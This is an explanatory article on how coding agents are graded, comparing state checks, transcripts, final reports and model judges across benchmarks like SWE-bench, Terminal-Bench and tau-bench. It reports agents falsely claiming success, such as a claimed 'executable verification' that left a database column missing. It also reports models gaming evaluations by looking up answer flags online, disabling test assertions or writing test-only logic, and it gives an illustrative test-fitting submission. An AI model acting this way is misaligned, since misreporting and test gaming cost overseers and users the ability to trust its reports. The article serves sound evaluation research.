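# Grading coding agents by environment state or by what models report

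## What an agent leaves to be graded

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. Given a request, it reads and edits files, runs commands, and then writes a message about what it did. To decide whether the agent did the job, an evaluator can inspect the machine it worked on, usually by running tests on the code, or rely on an account of the work written by the agent or by another model that has read the record. The two methods give different results often enough that a success rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

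### The loop, the task and the score

The language model inside an agent only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex turns that text into work. A program sends the model a prompt with the user's request and a list of tools, such as a shell that runs commands. The model replies with a tool call or a message to the user. After a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for a single request. The loop ends when the model writes a message and calls no tool. Bolin points out that the main product is often the code on the user's machine, but that every turn still ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The loop as described doesn't compare that message with the files, so it can end this way even if architecture.md doesn't exist.

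The harness, or scaffold, is the program around the model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) defines the other basic terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at a task, and a grader scores some aspect of the attempt. Terminal-Bench, for example, is a collection of command-line tasks such as compiling software or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment) for the agent to work in, a test suite that checks completion, and a reference solution. If the reference solution passes the tests, the evaluator knows that the task is solvable and that the tests accept at least one correct answer.

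A benchmark is a set of such tasks, and its score is usually the share of trials that pass. Since a model's output varies from run to run, an agent has some probability *p* of passing a given task. If the trials are independent, the chance of at least one pass in *k* trials, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* trials pass, called pass^k, is *p*^*k*. An agent that passes a task three times out of four has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. Pass@k matters to a developer who can try several patches and keep the one that works, while pass^k matters to a company that puts an agent in front of customers and needs it to work every time.

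A score also measures a model and its harness together. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on the same 50 command-line tasks, for 300 trials in all. MiniMax M2.5 passed 38% of tasks in Goose and 46% in each of the other two. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48% in Goose and 50% in each of the others. With 50 tasks, each task counts for two percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval around Qwen's 48% runs from 34% to 62%, so most of these gaps could easily be chance. The difference in token use could not easily be chance, since OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose did. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers bill for them.

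### End state, transcript and final report

After a run, the evaluator has three things to work with. The end state is the files, repository, database and running services as they stand when the agent stops. The transcript records the full run: messages, tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning where it is visible. The final report is the agent's closing message and the last entry in the transcript. Anthropic calls the end state the "outcome", and many papers call the transcript a trace or trajectory. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was still inviting suggestions for standard terms.

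Anthropic illustrates the distinction with an agent that books flights. The agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent's statement is the final report, and the database is part of the end state. The transcript might show a booking call that succeeded, one that returned an error, or no call at all.

A coding agent can report that a feature works when trying the feature shows that it doesn't. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes one in which a developer asked an agent to re-verify work item by item and confirm that the feature functioned. The agent replied that it had reviewed everything, using methods that included "executable verification", and that 10 of 10 tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the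 database had no column called extra_ips.

None of the three is sufficient alone. An end state shows little of what the agent did along the way. For example, a reservation looks the same in the database whether or not the agent checked the customer's identity first. A transcript has this history, but it can run to hundreds of steps and mixes command output with the agent's optimistic commentary. The final report is short and easy to read, but it may not match what the agent did.

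### Who looks, and at what

Graders come in three kinds: programs, model judges and people. A program is fast and cheap and gives the same answer every time, but it may reject a good solution that takes an unexpected form. A model judge, a language model asked to decide whether a run succeeded or met a rubric, handles open-ended work better. But its verdicts can vary when it grades the same run more than once, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human experts. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

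Any of these graders can inspect any of the three things a run leaves behind. For coding, most people think of a state check, a program that inspects the end state, usually by running tests. A program can also read the transcript, for example to confirm that the agent opened a certain file or ran the test suite before finishing, or it can read only the agent's answer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) documents an example of grading only the answer for its evaluation software, Inspect. The agent has to find a secret string, the "flag", in a hacking challenge, and the grader passes the run if the flag appears in the submitted answer.

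That grader never inspects the machine, so it is reliable only as long as nobody can learn the flag without solving the challenge, which is no longer guaranteed once solutions are online. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report for CAISI that models searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs in challenges of this type. They found these cases by using an AI tool to help them read the transcripts, which the grader had not examined.

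"State against model judgment" therefore combines two choices, what the grader examines and who or what the grader is. A model judge that can run the submitted code has access to the end state, while a program that searches the agent's closing message for the word "done" has access only to a claim, however reproducible its verdict. Anthropic recommends using programs as graders where possible. It usually recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that test designers did not foresee. It also recommends reading transcripts, since a failed grade may mean that the agent made a mistake or that the grader rejected a valid solution.

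### The claim against the result

Take the simplest comparison, between what the agent claims in its final report and what a state check finds:

| | State check passes | State check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent claims success** | Confirmed success | False success |
| **Agent reports failure** | Unclaimed success | Honest failure |

The names in the right-hand column follow Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. False success is the cell that worries people who deploy agents, because unlike a crash or a refusal, it gives no sign of failure. Unclaimed success is less familiar but does occur. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated household robots separately on the state of the room and on the robot's closing report. It describes an agent that turns on a lamp as asked, then keeps moving around because it has not detected that the job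 is finished.

Real runs do not always fit the two rows. Some agents hedge, and some stop without saying whether they succeeded. Advani keeps a separate "ambiguous" class for failed runs whose closing message could be read as reporting either success or failure, or reports neither.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave coding agents series of requests on real open-source projects and graded each submission with tests that the agents could not see. From runs of five models, they drew 300 submissions that failed those tests and 300 that passed, then used fixed text-matching rules to identify which agents had claimed success. The agents had done so somewhat more often in the failed submissions (79.3%) than in the passing ones (69.7%).

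The direction of that gap is weak evidence. A single model, Claude Fable 5, accounts for most of it, and without that model the difference is within the range of chance. The other 20.7% of failed submissions are not all honest reports of failure, either. GPT-5.6 claimed success in only 40% of its failures and 35% of its passes, and Cuadron and Gupta note that such rates depend on whether a model writes closing text at all. The sample contains equal numbers of passes and failures by design, so it cannot show how common false success is overall. For these models, though, a claim of success was almost no help in predicting whether a submission would pass the hidden grader.

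An agent can also claim success falsely without lying. In 61.3% of the failed submissions, the last test run before the agent claimed success had passed, so the agent had some evidence for its claim, but the evidence was too weak.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, includes an audit of final reports against the record of each run. All nine reports that the record did not support claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. That sample is small. If one admission in ten were false, 21 in a row would still hold up about one time in nine. The audit also used only the agent's own development record, so a failure on tests outside that record did not count against a report. Still, it makes sense to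 check claims of completion, while admissions of failure are probably worth believing.

### What the table leaves out

The table shows whether a run passed, but not how. Hamin and Edelman found models that passed coding tasks by looking up a newer version of the code, by disabling assertions (the lines in a test that state what must be true), or by adding logic that served only the tests. They define cheating on an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. In a corrupt success, the end state is right but the agent broke a required rule or procedure, as when an airline agent skips a mandatory policy check and still makes a correct booking. Advani treats corrupt successes as separate from false successes because they pass the check that false successes fail. If the agent reports that it is done, both cheating runs and corrupt successes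 are recorded in the "confirmed success" cell. A disabled assertion may be visible in the files afterwards, but a looked-up answer or a skipped policy check will often show only in the transcript.

The table also takes the check's verdict as the truth. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use the term outcome validity for the property that a positive result really does indicate success, and they point out that poor unit tests can err in both directions. A wrong pass, or false positive, is a check accepting bad work. A wrong failure, or false negative, is a check rejecting good work. A few lines of Python are enough to produce both:

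```python
# Task: write is_leap(year) for the Gregorian calendar.

# Visible tests: the agent can read and run these while it works
assert is_leap(2024)
assert not is_leap(2023)

# The agent's submission
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

# Hidden test: the evaluator runs this afterwards
assert not is_leap(1900)
```

The submission passes both visible tests but is wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. An evaluator who ran only the visible tests would wrongly record a pass, but the hidden test on 1900 reveals the mistake. Keeping some tests hidden also protects against code written only to fit the visible ones. An agent that can read those could submit `return year == 2024` and pass both.

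Hidden tests can also fail correct code by enforcing requirements the task never stated. Suppose the evaluator adds a test requiring `is_leap(0)` to raise an error because the calendar has no year zero. A standard, correct implementation returns True for year zero, so it would fail. The task never mentioned year zero, so the agent couldn't have anticipated the requirement.

Both errors occur in published benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of those tasks ask for changes that the rules forbid, so an agent passes them by doing nothing. The opposite error occurred on CORE-Bench, where Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. The score rose to 95% after repairs to the grading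 and tasks and a switch to a less restrictive harness. If an agent reported success at the end of a run rejected for this reason, the table would list it as a false success even though the agent was right.

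## How benchmarks check the end state

To write a state check, someone has to decide in advance which end states count as success. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form for tasks graded this way. Each task has a prompt, an initial environment, a set *S* of acceptable final states, and a verifier, which is a program that checks whether the agent's end state *s* is in *S*. The agent succeeds if *s* ∈ *S*. The evaluator gives the agent the prompt and the environment but hides the acceptable states and the verifier.

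For a coding task, *S* contains every version of the repository that completes the task. There are far too many to list, so the verifier can only approximate *S* and may pass incorrect solutions or fail correct ones. The widely used benchmarks SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench, τ-bench and AppWorld approximate *S* in different ways.

### Repositories and containers

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub issues, mostly bug reports, in popular Python projects. The project's maintainers have already fixed each issue, and their fix came with tests. Grading goes as follows:

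1. The harness takes the agent's patch, a file listing the lines it added and removed, and applies it to a clean copy of the repository from before the maintainers' fix.
2. It restores the test files that the maintainers changed, which overwrites any edits the agent made to them, and adds the maintainers' new tests.
3. It runs two named groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the fix and must now pass. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before and must still pass.

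The fail-to-pass tests show whether the agent fixed the bug, and the pass-to-pass tests show whether it broke something else. A patch must pass every test in both groups. Restoring the test files prevents the simplest kind of tampering with the checks, but it protects only the files that the harness restores. Only the patch reaches the clean copy, so nothing else the agent did on its own machine counts. For example, a fix that works only because the agent also installed a missing package will fail.

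Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers screened, rose from 40% to above 80% in one year, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro applies the same two-group rule to harder tasks. It has 731 public tasks and an active leaderboard as of September 2026, according to the vendor Morph.

Terminal-Bench covers work that doesn't fit into a patch, such as configuring a network or training a model. In its first version, released in May 2025 with 80 tasks, the harness ran the tests in the container that the agent had used. This makes it easy to check a running system. For example, a test can request a page from the web server that the agent set up. But the agent controlled the container, so it could have altered the test runner or the programs that the tests call.

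Terminal-Bench's design changed with version 3.0 in July 2026. The harness now copies the agent's work out of its container, logs it, and uploads it to a separate container where the verifier runs. The copied files can be source code, database snapshots, compiled programs, or images of whole virtual machines. The Terminal-Bench team says this separation prevents many ways of gaming the grader. It probably also has a drawback, since the verifier can examine only what the harness copies. The team also tests each new task with an agent that tries to cheat, as well as with honest agents and the reference solution.

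Terminal-Bench 4.0, the current version, dates from August 2026 and has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Compared with 3.0, it removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and set a flat limit of eight hours per attempt. Evaluators can now use the version number to decide what to do with old results. If the first number changes, they must rerun the agents, because the tasks or the agents' environment changed. If the middle number changes, only a verifier changed, so they can regrade the saved files without rerunning any agent. If the last number changes, old scores remain valid.

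### Databases

τ-bench, which has an agent serve simulated customers under a company's policy, compares databases. As systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* describes it, the benchmark compares the environment at the end of the conversation with an annotated target state. The original release had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. If the comparison covers the whole database, the author doesn't have to anticipate particular mistakes, since any missing, wrong or extra row makes the two databases differ.

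Its successor, τ²-bench, came out in June 2025 and added telecom support tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools. The final state in these tasks depends partly on whether the agent guided the customer through the right steps. Sierra, the company behind the series, released the current version, τ³-bench, in March 2026. It has 375 tasks in airline, retail, telecom and banking, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench*, and includes Sierra's corrections to many of the older tasks.

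AppWorld, from 2024, is a simulated world of apps and people in which agents write code that calls the apps. Its unit tests compare the database before and after the run. Some tests require the changes the task called for, and others reject unrequested changes. An agent that pays back a friend but also deletes an unrelated message should therefore fail. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, note that these tests accept alternative solutions and still detect collateral changes. That flexibility is the main advantage over a single target state, but the test author has to write down which differences are acceptable.

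### A refund, row by row

Suppose a customer has bought headphones for $60 and a cable for $10 in order 1001, and asks for a refund on the headphones only. Another customer has bought the same headphones in order 1002. The store's database has a table of purchased items:

| Line | Order | Item | Price | Status before | Correct status after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1001 | headphones | 60 | delivered | refunded |
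| 2 | 1001 | cable | 10 | delivered | delivered |
| 3 | 1002 | headphones | 60 | delivered | delivered |

It also has a table of refunds, which is empty before the run. Afterwards it should contain one row:

| Refund | Line | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 60 |

A state check in the style of AppWorld could consist of four assertions:

```python
# before and after hold each table as {row id: row}
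items, refunds = after["items"], after["refunds"]

# A. The requested refund exists, for the right line and amount
assert any(r["line"] == 1 and r["amount"] == 60
           for r in refunds.values())

# B. There is exactly one refund
assert len(refunds) == 1

# C. Line 1 changed in its status and nowhere else
assert items[1] == {**before["items"][1], "status": "refunded"}

# D. Every other line is unchanged
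others_before = {k: v for k, v in before["items"].items() if k != 1}
others_after = {k: v for k, v in items.items() if k != 1}
assert others_after == others_before
```

Python stops at the first assertion that fails, so each faulty end state below has one assertion that rejects it:

| What the agent left behind | Error | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|
| Refund R1, with line 1 marked "refunded" | none | accepted |
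| No refund, although the agent told the customer it was done | missing change | A |
| A refund of 70, for the whole order | wrong change | A |
| A refund on line 3, which belongs to someone else | wrong change | A |
| Refund R1 and an identical refund R2 | extra change | B |
| Refund R1, but line 1 still marked "delivered" | missing change | C |
| Refund R1, with the cable also marked "refunded" | extra change | D |

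An author in a hurry would write only assertion A. It would accept the double refund and the change to the cable, because the expected refund is present in both cases. All four assertions together cover only two tables, so the run would still pass if the agent also overwrote the customer's address.

A comparison in the style of τ-bench would replace the four assertions with a single line, `assert after == expected`, and would check the address if the snapshots included the customer table. It would also reject correct work whenever a harmless detail, such as a randomly generated refund number, varied, so the test author has to make those details predictable or exclude them. If store policy allowed either a card refund or store credit, a single target state would reject one of them. Anthropic reports a similar case on τ²-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding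 a policy loophole that served the customer better.

Li and colleagues built 507 tasks like this one for business settings such as retail, hotels and car insurance. Each check returns 0 or 1, and a run's score is the product of these results, so a single failed check fails the task. For a partial refund, the checks cover the order, the refund, and whether any unrelated customer or item changed. Many of the failed runs had ended cleanly after valid calls that changed the database, so a monitor that watched only for error messages would have missed them.

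They also ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of individual attempts and passed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If it had a 66.5% chance of passing every task, it would have passed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. It must therefore pass nearly half of the tasks almost every time and be much less reliable on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of attempts but only 10.9% of tasks on all 20, so more of its successes came from tasks it passed only some of the time.

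### Failures that show up in the state

Liang and colleagues tested what an evaluator loses without real state. Their 40 tasks use working calendars, email, notes and reminders. They made a second version of each task in which the agent described the changes in text instead of making them, and ran two models on both versions. Average scores out of 100 were higher on the text version, rising from 59.8 to 66.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59.7 to 64.6 for Qwen3.5-Plus. With two models and 40 tasks, gains of this size could be partly luck. Clearer evidence comes from the seven of 80 comparisons that Liang and colleagues attributed to failures in execution, where the text version scored about 77 points higher on average.

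In the main experiment, which tested 11 models, 95.4% of failed runs included a missing, incomplete or misdirected change to one of the applications. Agents often produced plausible intermediate work but failed to get it into the calendar or mailbox.

The same benchmark also shows that a check of the end state can miss errors when the evaluator records too little of that state. Its snapshot tools list notes by title, reminders by name, and calendar events only for the next 30 days. Two notes with the same title and different text therefore look identical, and an event that the agent put in the wrong month may not appear. A task's own verifier can read more than the snapshot tools do, but someone has to think to add those checks.

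Agents have particular trouble when the environment already contains something wrong. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents 362 command-line tasks that begin with half-finished, outdated or contradictory records. In one task, the task board lists an outdated follow-up for a product release in Seattle. The agent has to retire that entry, create the correct one and add a matching calendar event. Agents typically retired the old entry without creating its replacement, or created the replacement without retiring the old entry, and then behaved as if they had finished. The seven models passed between 0% and 17% of tasks of this type.

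Many of these runs nearly passed. Lai and colleagues also computed a partial score, the weighted share of checks that a run satisfies. Across all tasks that involved repairing bad records, GPT-5.4 fully passed 12% but had an average partial score of 0.62. Partial credit helps developers find out what went wrong, but it can mislead users, since a board with both the old and the new entry may be more confusing than an unchanged one.

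Models differed most on tasks where much of the work was already done, with pass rates from 17% for Kimi-K2.5 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one such task, a release in New York already has its board entry and calendar event, and only a file and an email are missing. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the model looked at the existing records before acting. Models that didn't tended to create the entry and the event again, and the check for duplicates failed those runs even if everything else was right. A check only for the required records would have passed them.

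### When the reply hides the result

In all of these tasks, the agent could in principle learn from the tools' replies whether its actions had worked. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that information. It tested 15 open-weight models, all small enough for a workstation, on 12 tasks that require a change of state, such as booking a train, posting an invoice or submitting a code change. One task is a longer version of the refund above, with five items and a store policy to apply. When the agent first calls the crucial operation, the reply is only "submitted", "pending" or "processing", with a message that the result isn't confirmed yet.

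Each model did each task twice, once where the operation had taken effect and once where it had not. Both runs looked identical to the agent up to and including the reply. In a refund task, an agent that just tries again will issue a second refund if the first one went through, while an agent that assumes success will leave the customer without a refund if it didn't. Looking up the list of refunds before deciding works in both runs, and every task offers some way to make this kind of check.

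With normal replies, the models completed 70 of 180 runs. With unclear replies, they completed 67 of 180 when the operation had taken effect and 14 of 180 when it had not. The unclear reply appeared in 310 of those 360 runs, because some agents never reached the operation. In 63 of the 310, the agent successfully looked up the state before any retry. In 12 it retried first. In the remaining 235 it did neither, and in 214 of these it submitted its work as finished.

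Among the 235 runs, agents reached the goal in 52 of the 119 where the operation had taken effect and in none of the 116 where it had not. In those 116, an agent could have succeeded only by issuing the operation, such as a refund, again. The agents in the 52 successful runs had no better grounds for stopping than those in the 116, and they passed because the operation happened to have worked. A benchmark that tested only runs where the operation had taken effect would have given them full credit. The two strongest models each completed 11 of the 12 tasks when replies were normal. When replies were unclear, one completed 11 of 24 runs and the other 12, which is about what one would expect from an agent that always assumes success.

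Zhu and colleagues made both of these breakdowns after seeing the results, and larger models may well check more often. But the experiment shows how to make a state check sensitive to whether an agent verifies its work. If the evaluator varies the hidden state, an agent that doesn't look can't be right every time.

### Runs that end in the same state

Varying the hidden state gets around a limit of every individual state check. If a grade depends only on the end state, two runs that finish in the same state get the same grade, whatever the agent did or said along the way. Adding more assertions doesn't change this, and neither does replacing the program with a model judge that sees only the end state.

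Three agents could leave the same correct tables in the refund example, and all three would pass. One confirms the customer's identity, issues the refund and reports it accurately. Another never asks who the customer is. A third marks the cable as refunded by mistake, changes it back, and then tells the customer to expect $70. Similarly, two coding agents could submit identical patches, even though one ran the tests first and the other only claimed to have run them.

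The way out is to record more. Suppose the store's software writes every call to a log that the agent can't edit, and the evaluator treats the log as part of the end state. The three runs now end in different states, and a program can tell them apart:

```python
calls = [entry["tool"] for entry in log]

assert "verify_identity" in calls
assert calls.index("verify_identity") < calls.index("issue_refund")
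```

Li and colleagues explicitly define the state of a run to include an event log as well as the database. Anthropic's example of a refund grader likewise requires both a processed refund and a call that verifies the customer's identity.

AGIBenchmark keeps such a log and uses it to grade separately whether the agent reached the goal, whether it respected the rules on the way, and whether the evidence supports its report. In the code-repair task, a patch that passes every hidden test can still fail on evidence if the log contains no passing test run on the submitted version. It can also fail on rules if the agent had earlier tried to write to a protected file.

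The log can reveal violations that the final state doesn't show. In a real run of an office task, an agent changed an entry it was supposed to leave alone, then changed it back in the next step. The rules count any change as a violation. Zhu and colleagues had commissioned a second scoring program to test the first, and it initially missed this violation because it compared only the final state. Such cases were rare in their data. Of 276 runs that reached the goal and had all three grades, 3 broke a rule and 8 lacked the required evidence. However, their rules mostly forbid specific actions, and a benchmark with stricter procedures could find many more.

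The agent's statements can also become part of the state if it has to make them through a tool. In AGIBenchmark's train-booking task, the agent must send the traveler an itinerary, and the environment stores what it sent. The scorer compares the itinerary with the actual bookings and requires the reported spending to match to the cent. Free text is harder to check this way. Li and colleagues use yes-or-no rubrics to grade the agent's final response in 30 of their 507 tasks. The rubrics check, for example, whether the response includes required disclosures and is consistent with what the agent did.

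A log records only the events that pass through it. It can show that an agent requested the list of refunds, but not that the agent understood the answer, as Zhu and colleagues caution about their own counts. If a coding agent has a shell, its command log may contain only one line for a script that changes a hundred files. The log also has to be kept where the agent can't edit it. If it is an ordinary file in the agent's container, the agent can rewrite it, so it is no more reliable than the agent's final report.

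### Tests sample a program's behavior

The refund check reads the rows themselves, so it misses nothing in the two tables. Code is harder to check completely because what matters is how it behaves when run, and it can usually run on far more inputs than anyone could try. AGIBenchmark's three software tasks use small packages, and Zhu and colleagues specify 13 hidden tests for one task and 19 for another. When a patch passes, the evaluator knows that it behaved correctly in the tested cases and infers that it would in others.

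The strength of the inference depends on how the author chose the tests. If a program is wrong on a fraction *f* of inputs and the author picks *n* inputs at random, the chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*. A program that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 51% chance of passing 13 tests and a 38% chance of passing 19. The faulty leap-year function from the previous section, which treats every fourth year as a leap year, is wrong in only 3 of every 400 years. Nineteen random years would miss the error about 87% of the time, while an author who knows the rule about centuries needs to test only the year 1900. Well-chosen tests are therefore far better than random ones at finding mistakes the author anticipated, but not at finding mistakes nobody thought of. They also have no advantage against code that special-cases the tested inputs, if the agent can find out what those are.

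Evaluators can test more inputs if they don't have to work out each correct answer by hand. For a task that asks the agent to reorganize code without changing its behavior, Zhu and colleagues run the old and new versions on the same hidden inputs and compare the results. They also replace the shared function the agent wrote with a modified one and check that the results change. If the results stay the same, the agent wrote the function but the program still runs the old code.

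Formal proofs avoid the sampling problem. Some Terminal-Bench tasks have the agent submit a proof in Lean or Coq, languages in which a program can verify every step. A proof that passes establishes the stated theorem for every case it covers, so a person only has to check that the theorem is the one the task required.

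## How benchmarks grade from transcripts and model judgments

A program cannot fully check the end state of some coding tasks, such as explaining how a codebase works, writing documentation, or building a web page that people find easy to use. Benchmarks often use a model to judge such work, and the verdict depends on what the judge can see. Some judges read only the agent's answer, while others read the transcript, inspect the files, or use the finished application.

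### The final report alone

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 124 questions about real codebases, most of which an agent can answer properly only by running the software. A model judge grades each answer against a rubric, an expert-written checklist that averages 10.5 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer must satisfy all of them to pass. One question asks why an email service sometimes routes replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 reproduced the fault in a running copy and traced several replies, but its answer failed because it never tried a reply that matched no contact, a case the rubric required.

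Grading the answer makes sense here because the answer is what the agent is asked to produce. But a judge that sees only the answer can't tell whether the agent observed the events it describes, and an invented log excerpt with the right values would satisfy the same item as a real one. The all-or-nothing rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each satisfied item, a fully correct answer would fail about 19% of the time.

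### The whole transcript

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) uses model judges to read the record of an entire coding session. An agent works through 16 scenarios twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with an irritable one. Judges then score the end result, compliance with instructions, avoidable mistakes, tool use and how pleasant the agent was to work with. Each score comes with a written review that cites places in the record. The record includes the final state of the repository, which the judges only read.

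Reviews of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, cited final reports in which the model claimed that checks had passed, although the transcript contained failed checks. A judge given only the report would have had no reason to doubt it.

The overall score is the plain average of the five judge scores and the pass rate on formal checks such as tests, so an agent that failed the formal checks on every run could still score up to 83 out of 100.

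Podivilov and colleagues have only an informal impression, from small internal trials, that their judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. To measure whether judges favor their own model family, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compare the same pairs of runs by those two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of comparisons each judge picked its own family's agent, and in 5% each picked the other's. The bias was strongest on pleasantness, the most subjective score.

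Two other studies compared judges with people more systematically. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 labeled the actions in coding transcripts and the stage at which failed runs went wrong. It agreed with three human annotators on about 94% of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with the majority vote of three annotators on 200 runs. The judges agreed well with people on which files an agent had read and whether it had damaged its environment. They had trouble judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that requires tracking every action across a long log. Judges therefore seem better at recognizing single events than at assessing behavior across a whole run.

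### Transcript checks without a judge

Without using a model, a program can find many single events in a transcript, such as the agent opening a file or running the tests, and it can count turns and tokens. People have to decide what the program looks for, but the search itself requires no judgment.

Finding a test command among the agent's tool calls doesn't show that the tests passed, unless the program also reads the command's output.

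A match in a log may also need interpretation. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate machine-learning papers without using the original authors' code. A program searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden web addresses and passed any matches to human reviewers, since an address can appear in a log even if the agent never used the site. The reviewers confirmed ten violations and set those scores to zero.

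Programs and model judges can disagree badly even when they grade the same property. *AgentLTL* (2026) used both to decide whether tool-using agents' answers were grounded in what the tools had returned. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 transcripts. But the program accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, and two graders accepting answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, so kappa was only 0.09. The figures also imply that both accepted only about 2.5% of answers, which means the program rejected most of the answers the judge accepted. Either could be wrong. A program applies its rule consistently, but the rule may not capture what people mean by "grounded".

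### Files, with or without the transcript

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), judges receive the task, the transcript, the submitted code, a reference solution and the results of the benchmark's own tests. They must distinguish tests the agent planned from tests it ran, and the agent's own checks from the benchmark's. Three models assess each run separately. A final adjudication then settles the labels, which may not be decided by majority vote.

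PaperBench gives its judge the files but not the agent's transcript. The agent submits a repository with a script that should reproduce the paper's results. The evaluators copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there, which separates results the code really produces from numbers the agent typed in. The judge then works through a rubric shaped like a tree, with 8,316 individual requirements across 20 papers. It marks each of these 1 or 0, and every node above them gets the weighted average of its children:

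score = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

If a requirement of weight 3 passes and its neighbor of weight 1 fails, their parent scores 0.75. The score at the top of the tree is the agent's score for that paper.

The judge reads different files for different requirements. To decide whether the agent implemented a method, it reads the source code. To decide whether a result matches the paper, it reads the script, its log and the output files, but not the rest of the code. A whole submission is often too long for the model, so the judge first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten.

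Starace and colleagues tested the judge on five replication attempts that people had graded requirement by requirement. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing. It cost about $66 to grade one submission, while a human expert needed tens of hours. They acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert, and they leave it to future work to test the judge on submissions designed to fool it. Newer models may well do better.

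### Judges that open the workspace or use the application

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used an agent as the judge. For each requirement, the judge maps the project, finds and reads the relevant files, and decides whether the coding agent met the requirement. It can also retrieve passages from the transcript, but it does not run the code. The researchers tested it on 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total, which three coding agents had attempted. Three experts graded every attempt separately and then debated until they agreed.

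The agent judge matched the experts' consensus on 90.4% of requirements when it graded OpenHands, one of the three coding agents, from the workspace alone. A plain model judge without the agent judge's tools matched on 60.4%. This is barely better than the 57.1% it would have matched by rejecting everything, since the experts found that OpenHands had met only 42.9%. Adding the transcript raised the plain judge's agreement to 70.8% but hardly changed the agent judge's, which was 90.2%. For the other two coding agents, the transcript raised the agent judge's agreement by about three percentage points.

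The experts' own first verdicts matched the later consensus 85% to 89% of the time on average, depending on the coding agent. The judge was therefore about as reliable as one expert, and it cost $31, compared with an estimated $1,298 for the experts' time. Giving the judge a memory of earlier verdicts backfired, because one mistake led to others. *AJ-Bench* (2026) also found that judges with tools consistently beat judges without them on 155 tasks.

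A judge can also use the software as a customer would. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for some of its 20 very long tasks, such as building a working copy of the chat service Slack. Ordinary tests first check the server, the stored data and security. A model then opens the running application in a browser, tries to sign up, find a channel and send a message, and records evidence for each item of a rubric. A separate judge turns the evidence into scores. The final score is the lower of the two stages' scores, so a high score from the judge can't make up for failed tests.

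One Slack copy passed all the server tests, but the browser stage revealed that users could not get past the registration window. Desai and colleagues do not report how often this verifier agrees with people, and evidence on similar verifiers is mixed. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) also uses a browser agent to test generated web applications. In its step-by-step comparison of evaluators, agreement between pairs ranged from 31.8% to 93.6%, so the choice of evaluator can change the results a lot.

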